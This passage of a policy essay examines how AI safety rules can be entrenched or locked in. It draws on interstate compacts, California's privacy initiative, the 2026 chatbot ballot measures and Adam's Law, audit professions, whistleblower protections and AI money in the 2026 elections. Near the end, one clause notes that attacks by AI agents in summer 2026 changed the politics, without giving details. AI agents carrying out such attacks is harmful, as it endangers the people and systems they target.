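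States can also bind themselves to each other by a compact, which becomes federal law once Congress consents. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951) that a state can't escape a compact by declaring that it violates the state's own constitution. But in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Court let New Jersey leave a 1953 compact on policing their shared port, because the compact had no terms on withdrawal and required continuing performance. California, New York and Illinois could put a withdrawal procedure in a compact on frontier AI, but they would probably need consent from Congress, which has been debating whether to override their laws.

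The Colorado River Compact shows how a compact can lock in a wrong number. In 1922, after a run of wet years, negotiators gave the river's upper and lower basins 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year each. Since 2000 the river has carried only about 12 or 13 million a year in total. The states have worked around the figures with temporary agreements but have never replaced them, because any new figures would give at least one state less water than it is legally entitled to.

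Treaties bind a country towards other countries, but they protect rules from change at home less than their formality suggests. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court applied a statute excluding Chinese labourers even though the statute contradicted a treaty with China. US presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and no court has stopped them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to maintain measures for assessing and reducing risks, but any party can leave on three months' notice. The convention sets no thresholds, so it does not prevent countries from updating theirs. In the European Union, changing the founding treaties requires the agreement of every member state, but the AI Act is ordinary legislation, and the Parliament and the Council amended it within two years of its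 entry into force.

### California's privacy initiative

California offers the best test of entrenchment by voters. Its constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing an initiative statute without another statewide vote, unless the initiative permits it. No other state has a default this strict, and New York has no statewide initiative.

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the California ballot, but withdrew it when the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act. Business groups then sought bills to narrow that law. In 2020 about 56 percent of voters approved Mactaggart's second measure, Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act.

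The legislature can amend the initiative by a simple majority if the amendments are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the act. Under the act's stated principles, amendments may improve how it operates as long as they do not weaken consumer privacy, and they should take into account the effect on business and innovation. This resembles an anti-backsliding clause, except that it also binds the legislature.

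Legislators have used the power mostly to add protection. They classified immigration status as sensitive information in 2023 and data from the nervous system in 2024. Another 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. In 2025 they required browsers to offer, starting in 2027, a setting that tells websites not to sell the user's data. Legislators typically declare in these bills that the changes further the initiative's purposes. They made the same declaration in a 2021 bill that loosened the law slightly by exempting some boat-ownership records used for repairs and recalls from the right to opt out.

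A larger attempt to loosen the law failed. The initiative exempted most data about employees until January 1, 2023, and business groups asked for an extension. Several bills to extend the exemption died in 2022. The clause may have deterred some legislators, but opponents of an extension also had an advantage because the exemption would expire unless a new law passed.

No court seems to have struck down a privacy amendment under this clause, but California's Supreme Court has enforced a similar one. Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative on insurance rates, also allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. Legislators later exempted surety insurers from its rate rules and declared the exemption consistent with the initiative. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the court gave some weight to the legislature's view but examined the initiative's purposes independently and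 struck down the exemption.

### How the privacy agency narrowed its own rules

Proposition 24 also created a privacy agency and required it to write regulations on consumers' rights over automated decisions. The agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a broad draft that covered tools that substantially helped a person make a decision, profiling for targeted advertising, and the use of personal data to train some AI systems. Business groups objected to the cost. A group of legislators told the agency in February 2025 that it had exceeded its authority, and Governor Newsom urged it in April to reconsider.

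The board narrowed the draft in May and adopted the rules in July. They now apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The board dropped the advertising and training provisions. Agency staff estimated that the changes would reduce first-year costs for the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer be subject to them. Companies have until January 2027 to comply.

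The amendment clause did not stop the agency from narrowing its own draft, because the clause limits only what legislators may enact. The initiative also left the board open to political influence, since the governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders appoint its five members and can remove their appointees at will.

The evidence for the cuts mainly concerned cost, so most of them weakened the rules. The legal objection was stronger. Mactaggart, who by then sat on the board, had voted against advancing the broad draft because he thought it went beyond privacy into general AI regulation. If the initiative's author reads its mandate more narrowly than the agency does, a court might too. But doubts about the agency's authority over AI training don't justify letting an employer avoid the rules by having a manager review a hiring tool's recommendation.

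Proposition 24 appropriates at least $10 million a year to the agency, adjusted for inflation, so a hostile legislature can't defund the agency by leaving it out of the budget.

### The AI measures proposed for 2026

OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media each proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots for November 2026, then merged them in January as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The merged text included age estimation, independent audits and limits on emotional manipulation. Common Sense Media said it would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot".

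Reports differed on how firmly the measure would have bound the legislature. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) described it as a constitutional amendment, which only another statewide vote could change. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, legislators could have changed it by a two-thirds vote. LAist is probably right, because both reports say the measure needed 546,651 signatures, which is the requirement for an initiative statute.

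Critics disliked the rigidity under either reading. State Senator Steve Padilla, who had written California's existing chatbot law, told CalMatters that the measure would set an unnecessarily high bar for later revision. John Bennett of the advocacy group CITED made the same point to KQED, in an interview LAist published. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the measure partly because it would make stronger rules difficult later. His group also objected that the text defined child protection by "severe harms", which might exclude emotional distress. Decrypt reported that more than two dozen organisations asked OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee while lawmakers worked on a bill.

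The sponsors put the ballot measure on hold after meetings with opponents in February and turned to the legislature, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Legislators passed SB 1119 on August 31. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) lists age checks, parental tools and independent audits among the bill's requirements, which are much like those in the ballot measure. Newsom signed it in September as Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including emotionally manipulative output. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in negotiating the text. Because the law is an ordinary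 statute, legislators can amend it next year to fix problems, but the same companies can also ask them to weaken it.

Two other measures would have created state bodies to oversee AI companies. Alexander Oldham, who proposed them and had no campaign experience, withdrew them in February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his ties to the industry, including a stepsister who works at Anthropic. Oldham called that a coincidence, and Anthropic, which also opposed the measures, denied any connection, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026).

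Such failures are normal. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that 2,152 initiatives have been submitted since 1911. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35 percent of those passed, so about one in fifteen submitted initiatives succeeded. The paper also notes that a sponsor can withdraw a measure before the election if the legislature offers a compromise, and initiatives have been most useful to technology regulation through this bargaining. In both 2018 and 2026, the prospect of an initiative that legislators could not easily change helped to produce a law they could amend more easily.

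Signature drives cost millions of dollars, so the threat is most credible from groups with money. CalMatters reports that DoorDash, Uber and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating drivers as employees. The initiative requires a seven-eighths vote in each chamber for amendments, so six of the state's 40 senators can block any amendment. An AI company could use the same kind of supermajority requirement to lock in a weak safety rule.

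### Why today's majority should not rule tomorrow's

The democratic objection goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who thought that the earth belongs to the living and that laws should lapse after a generation. Anyone who was too young to vote in 2020 lives under Proposition 24 without having had a say. James Madison replied to Jefferson in 1790 that if all laws expired together, people would lose their legal rights and fight violently over what the new laws should be. His reply justifies letting laws continue until somebody repeals them, but it doesn't justify letting a legislature restrict their repeal, which Posner and Vermeule support.

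A better reply is that short-lived majorities can also do lasting damage. If a majority that lasts two years repeals a safety duty and a catastrophe follows, later voters cannot undo the catastrophe. Entrenching the duty would then protect those voters' choices as well as restrict them. But this argument holds only if the majority that entrenched the duty was right about the danger, and Sterk's worry about interest groups applies to whoever wrote the rule.

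Initiatives have a stronger democratic claim than entrenched statutes because voters approve them and can undo them. In California, the legislature can put a change to an initiative statute on the ballot by a simple majority. Voters then decide, though they may have to wait up to two years to do so. Voters' judgement also has limits. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians like making laws directly but find many initiatives too complicated and think special interests have too much influence.

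### Entrenching a review instead of a number

Posner and Vermeule accept that the right balance between stability and flexibility varies by field. They also concede that binding a later legislature may prevent it from using what it has since learned. That loss would be large in AI law, because legislators are setting thresholds based on a few years of evidence.

Supermajority requirements make the problem worse by limiting how large a change can pass. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* calls this a second bias of entrenchment, on top of the difficulty of changing anything. Suppose legislators' preferred levels of strictness are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the rule stands at 2. Each legislator votes for a proposal if it is closer to his or her preferred level than 2 is. Any level up to 8 can pass by simple majority, but if changes need two-thirds, nothing above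 about 4.7 can. If new evidence then supports a level of 7, legislators may raise the rule to 4.7, but no further vote will take it higher. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, makes the general point that entrenchment encourages only minor change even though outdated laws need major change.

A compute threshold or a list of required tests is therefore poorly suited to a constitution, a compact or an initiative that legislators can't amend. A duty to review them is much better suited. If a review every two years proves useless, the state has wasted only some officials' time. The democratic objection also has little force against a review duty, because decisions about the threshold and tests are left to whoever holds office when the review is finished.

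In California, an initiative could require an independent body to review the thresholds every two years and require each chamber of the legislature to vote on its recommendations. It could also guarantee the body's budget, as Proposition 24 does for the state's privacy agency, and leave the thresholds to ordinary law. Giving the reviewers fixed terms would avoid a weakness of the privacy agency's board, whose members lack them.

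If the initiative also contained safety duties, it should let a simple majority of legislators amend them to further its purposes, and those purposes would need careful wording. If the only stated purpose were to reduce catastrophic risk, a court following *Amwest* might strike down an amendment that exempted harmless models, however good the evidence that they were harmless, because the amendment would not reduce risk. Adding a second purpose, to remove duties that independent evidence shows to be unnecessary, would allow such amendments. Companies would then argue over what counts as independent, so the initiative should say who decides.

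## Building institutions and groups that will defend the rule

Few drafters can get a safety rule into a constitution or onto a ballot. An ordinary statute can still last for decades if enough people have jobs, investments or organisations that its repeal would harm. This protection is called *political lock-in*. It leaves later majorities freer than a supermajority requirement does, because they can repeal the rule by an ordinary vote if they accept the political consequences.

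In his work on regulation, James Q. Wilson used the term "interest-group politics" for situations in which a rule's costs and benefits both fall on small groups. A compulsory yearly audit could create that situation for AI. A firm that earns most of its income from the audits will notice when a legislature drops a duty, even though citizens who each gain a dollar's worth of safety may not notice the change.

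### Reforms that lasted and reforms that unravelled

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. His main conclusion, according to Brown University's summary of the book, is that lasting reforms destroy the old arrangement of interests around a policy and change its politics. His cases include the following.

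| Reform | What happened afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Airlines rebuilt their route networks, new rivals entered, and the old regulator closed | Lasted |
| Tax reform, 1986 | The same congressional committees kept the power to grant tax breaks | Eroded |
| Medicare catastrophic coverage, 1988 | Better-off pensioners faced a new charge before most of the benefits began | Congress repealed most of it in 1989 |
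| Acid rain trading, 1990 | Power companies bought cleaning equipment and tradable permits | Lasted |
| Farm subsidy reform, 1996 | Farm groups and their committees stayed in place, and crop prices fell | Congress was paying emergency subsidies by 1998 |

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled the airline business since 1938 (Avent-Holt, *Organizing Markets*, 2012), closed at the end of 1984. By then, airlines had bought aircraft and built hubs for a market without controls, so restoring controls would have wrecked their plans. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax benefits and cut rates, and Mehrotra and Bayer (2019) note that scholars and lawmakers have long celebrated it as the high point of tax reform. But nobody had to build anything that depended on a simple tax code. In 2005, a presidential panel counted nearly 15,000 changes to the code since the reform.

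The rule that limits mercury from American power plants is a closer comparison for an AI safety rule than airline deregulation, because it adds burdens to companies instead of removing them. The EPA adopted it in 2012 over strong industry opposition. When the first Trump administration moved in 2018 to withdraw the finding that served as the rule's legal basis, the power companies' trade associations asked the agency to keep the standards. Their members had already spent more than $18 billion on compliance, and repeal would not have returned the money. In 2020 the agency withdrew the finding but kept the standards. The companies' spending protected only the standards they had already paid to meet. The EPA tightened the rule in 2024, and the second Trump administration proposed undoing the tightening in 2025.

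Laws can also change who has political power. Levinson and Sachs (2015) argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that politicians protect their policies by using ordinary legislation to strengthen allies and weaken opponents. In one of their main cases, which Sachs also describes on OnLabor, white conservatives in the American South in the 1940s used restrictive labour law to weaken unions, which could then organise fewer voters against them. Supporters of an AI safety rule could use the same method, but so could supporters of a law that exempts AI developers from safety duties.

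Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore and two co-authors applied this thinking to climate policy in *Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems* (2012). They advised drafters to ask what would make a policy hard to reverse immediately, what would deepen support for it over time, and what would bring in new supporters. They did not test whether policies planned this way work.

Australia soon provided something like a test. In 2012 it introduced a carbon price, tax cuts and higher benefits to compensate households, and a public bank to finance clean energy. A new government repealed the carbon price in 2014 but let households keep most of the compensation, so the repeal left few of them worse off. The government also tried to abolish the bank, which was making a profit and had borrowers across the country. The bank survived because the Senate refused to abolish it.

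### An evaluation body that outlasts a government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department, exists only by administrative decision, so a commerce secretary could close it without a vote in Congress. If Congress established it by statute, abolishing it would require both chambers and the president. Cutting its budget would be easier, as when Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

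The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows the limits of stronger protections. Congress created the bureau in 2010 with a director on a five-year term and money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. The Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2024, but the next year an acting director ordered staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. Congress then cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half, though the bureau's statute remained in force throughout.

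A federal drafter therefore can't rely on fixed terms to protect members from removal. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let President Trump remove members of several independent commissions while their lawsuits continued. States have more freedom, because their own constitutions govern whom a governor may dismiss. Seats can also sit empty when fixed terms expire, so the statute should let members stay until a successor takes office.

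Fees from developers make an agency less dependent on the legislature, at least if the statute lets the agency spend them without a yearly vote. The American drug regulator, the FDA, has collected fees from drug companies since 1992. The companies want quick decisions on their products, so they have supported the fees at each five-year renewal. They also negotiate the agency's performance goals before each renewal, which gives them influence over the work they pay for. The danger is greater when one company supplies much of the money. Washington Mutual provided at least 12 percent of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which did little about the company's risky lending before the bank failed in 2008. If five AI developers shared an agency's costs equally, each would provide 20 percent. A statute can reduce the developers' influence by fixing the fee formula and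 leaving them no other regulator to choose.

CAISI would be harder to abolish if companies needed something from it. If purchasers or insurers relied on its test results, closing it would inconvenience them as well as safety advocates. But an agency whose survival depends on companies' goodwill may become reluctant to give them bad results.

### Whistleblowers and private lawsuits

SB 53 bars large developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers, but it mainly protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside that role who notices a problem has less protection. Employees who sue successfully can recover their legal fees. To remove these protections, opponents would have to pass a law against whistleblowers, whom the public tends to admire.

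Even while such a law stays in force, companies can weaken it by making employees afraid to use it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

The False Claims Act of 1863 shows how much rewards matter. It lets private people sue companies that defraud the US government, and gives them part of what the government recovers. In 1943 Congress cut the reward and barred suits based on information that the government already had. The law stayed in force, but few people used it. Congress reversed course in 1986, and whistleblowers can now usually keep 15 to 30 percent. They filed 979 suits in the 2024 financial year, and recoveries since 1986 exceed $75 billion. Lawyers who specialise in these cases have become some of the act's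 main defenders.

Whistleblower rewards would be weaker for AI because a broken safety promise usually leaves no stolen money to recover. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum fine is $1 million. Even a 30 percent share of that would be $300,000, which might not compensate a senior researcher for the loss of a career. A legislature that wants rewards to work would need to set higher fines.

Private enforcement can continue when an attorney general loses interest. Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 a violation. Businesses tried for years to end that right. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan counted separately, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. In 2024 legislators limited damages to one award per person but kept the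 right to sue.

Too many doubtful claims can turn legislators against private lawsuits. According to Mondaq, California's SB 690 (2026) ended private suits over certain kinds of website tracking after a wave of litigation, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. In the same session, SB 1119 gave children harmed by companion chatbots, and their parents, a right to sue. It was the only AI or privacy bill Mondaq reviews that did so.

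That right depends on actual harm, so it would not suit a duty to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a missing risk assessment may not have injured anyone yet. For such duties, a drafter could let citizens sue the agency when it misses a review, as the Clean Air Act does, and reserve damages suits for people who suffer harm.

### A profession of AI auditors

California's two audit laws of September 2026 create rules for a profession that hardly exists. According to Mondaq, SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write standards for independent verification organisations, which will check AI systems against laws and standards. AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered people from offering the audits it covers. From 2029, auditors must meet requirements on independence and transparency, and keep their records for at least ten years. Mondaq counts California as the third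 state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia, although CBS News reports that the governor's office called the standards the first in the nation.

These laws regulate the supply of audits, while Illinois's SB 315 creates demand by requiring large frontier developers to buy one every year. California's SB 1119 does the same for child safety audits of companion chatbots. If the demand lasts, audit firms will hire staff, universities may offer courses, and developers will organise their records around the yearly audit. Repealing the Illinois requirement would then put some people out of work and make others' training less valuable.

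That may take a long time. If ten frontier developers each paid $2 million a year for an audit, the whole profession would earn $20 million a year, less than three AI companies now spend on federal lobbying at their latest quarterly rate. The money would also come from the companies most likely to want the duty repealed, so auditors might not dare to defend it. A wider market, including audits of hiring tools and chatbots, would give auditors more clients and independence.

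An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors less dependent on their clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, covers 473 industrial plants that had to pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported plants as just below the legal limit when they were above it. For half the plants eligible for audits, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the three changes together, the study can't fully separate their effects. AI audits also involve more judgement than pollution readings do. But Illinois could adopt all three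 without changing what developers have to do.

| Device | What an opponent must do to undo it | How it can fail without repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation body created by statute | Abolish it by another statute | Budget cuts, departing staff, or developers who refuse access |
| Fixed terms | Change the statute or win a court case | Vacancies, or appointees who oppose the agency's work |
| Protected funding | Change the formula by statute | Officials decline the money, or fee-payers gain influence |
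| Whistleblower protection | Repeal it against likely public opposition | Fear, restrictive contracts and small remedies keep employees quiet |
| Private enforcement | Overcome lawyers and affected people | Weak lawsuits create a majority for limiting it |
| Audit profession | Take business away from firms and their staff | Auditors please the clients who pay them |

### When the defenders are wrong

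People who profit from a rule will defend it whether or not it works. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year for audits, and someone invents a monitoring system that finds the same problems for $4 million a year per developer. Switching would save the developers $80 million a year, but the auditors would lose $100 million in revenue. The auditors would have good reason to tell legislators that the new system is unsafe, and legislators might believe them because they are the recognised experts.

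Financial auditors, a profession that the disclosure laws had created, similarly helped to delay a needed update to those laws. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed to stop accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. The largest firms lobbied hard, dozens of members of Congress questioned the plan, and Levitt accepted a weaker rule. That year, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many of these services to companies they audited.

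Large companies may also defend a rule because it burdens their rivals. Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA, while its main competitors opposed it. The law let most existing cigarettes stay on the market but required companies to get approval for new products. It also limited advertising, which matters more to brands that customers don't know yet. The law had health benefits, and Philip Morris, a former opponent, helped it pass. But the law also made it harder to introduce products that might be less harmful than cigarettes.

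Critics of AI regulation also complain that it entrenches incumbents. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) attributes this view to the investors and executives who fund the campaign for lighter rules. Many of them are incumbents or have invested in one, so they are not neutral, but the tobacco case shows that regulation can have this effect. SB 53's revenue test limits this danger only until a later legislature lowers the threshold, perhaps with the large developers' support.

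A drafter can reduce the danger by giving defenders a stake in the rule's purpose instead of in one method. The register of auditors could be open to anyone whose method passes an independent test, so existing firms could earn money from a better replacement. Auditors should be able to give evidence to a review but not vote in it. The agency could also publish how many serious problems each kind of audit found and what it cost, which would make useless audits harder to defend.

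### Money and votes in the 2026 elections

A new profession will take years to gain political influence. Meanwhile, AI companies, investors and safety advocates are spending heavily on elections, mostly through *super PACs*. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network for lighter rules, does not oppose all regulation. It said it wanted a consistent national framework (Leading the Future, 2025), and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that this framework would override state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) puts Leading the Future's funds at $125 million and those of Public First's non-profit arm at $80 million,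 half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections.

| Network | Main donors | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 congressional candidates won, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 won |
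| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Smaller sums | All 10 candidates they opposed in the general election lost |

The spending and results for the two largest networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First reported its own figure. Other counts are lower. Gage gives $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, of which $44.4 million came from the side that wants stricter rules. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million across 68 seats. The larger figures probably include state races and other costs.

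The win rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, and it lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. The largest was South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing toward Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats.

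The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The result may have discouraged other legislators from writing AI laws, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. The fight also hurt the winning side. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Sledge's analysis found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

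Candidates didn't always agree with the donors who backed them either. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and that he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Polls suggest why the industry's money met resistance. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, want more regulation and 12 percent want less. Respondents most trusted independent experts to regulate AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). But most respondents to a September survey wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, according to CBS News'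 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). None of these questions covered incident deadlines or compute thresholds, and legislators can't determine how to vote on either from broad support for regulation.

Lobbying on such details continues between elections. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the total from the companies' own figures at $5.79 million and attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Across all industries, lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI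 Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, 2026). These totals cover chip exports, data centres and copyright as well as safety, and some of the money paid for lobbying for stricter rules.

The elections did give existing state laws new defenders in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Once the new Congress meets in January 2027, they can vote on whether federal law should override state rules. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Opponents can therefore still block a strong federal law, though if one passes, supporters can use the same rule to block its repeal.

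### Whether a weak first law leads to a stronger one

Supporters who can't get those 60 votes for a strong bill may have to consider a weak one. It might create an agency, produce evidence and win allies for the next attempt, but it might also let legislators say they have dealt with the problem.

The history of American drug law supports the hopeful view. A 1906 statute mainly banned false labels and adulterated products. The agency that enforced it collected examples of harmful products it had no power to stop, and showed them in a travelling exhibit in the 1930s. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it required proof that they worked. The disasters persuaded enough legislators to vote for the changes, but the agency had already gathered evidence and prepared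 a proposal.

Climate policy offers broader evidence. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues found that most governments with a carbon price had first supported renewable energy, which created companies that gained from stricter rules. This sequence fits the theory of political lock-in, but it doesn't prove that the early subsidies caused the later carbon prices. Governments whose voters care about the climate may be more likely to adopt both.

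The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 supports the pessimists. It left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without review, and the EPA generally had to find evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would produce that evidence. In 1991 a court struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos. Congress did not overhaul the act until 2016. Medicare is a milder example. Patashnik and Zelizer call it a tremendous political success but say it did not lead to the wider coverage some of its sponsors had hoped for.

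Experiments suggest that offering a mild measure can reduce support for a stronger one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that steered households towards green electricity. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the mild measure would achieve. The finding suggests that supporters of a weak AI law should be open about what it leaves undone, although survey answers may not predict how legislators vote.

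AI laws so far give mixed evidence on whether passing a weak law leads to stronger ones. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed the narrower SB 53, which did not require audits. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicted in February that audit provisions could return under the next governor. SB 813 and AB 1405 passed seven months later, under the same governor, and Illinois had by then gone further than California. But New York cut back its stronger bill partly to match SB 53. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 also changed the politics, so it is hard to credit SB 53 with the later laws.

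The drug and chemical laws were both weak at first, but the drug agency could gather evidence of the gaps in its law, while the chemical law made evidence hard to get. A weak AI law is therefore more worth supporting if it requires incident reports and funds a body that can publish them and recommend stricter duties. It is less worth supporting if it also overrides stronger state laws, because supporters would then give up existing protection in the hope of a later, stronger law that Congress may never pass.
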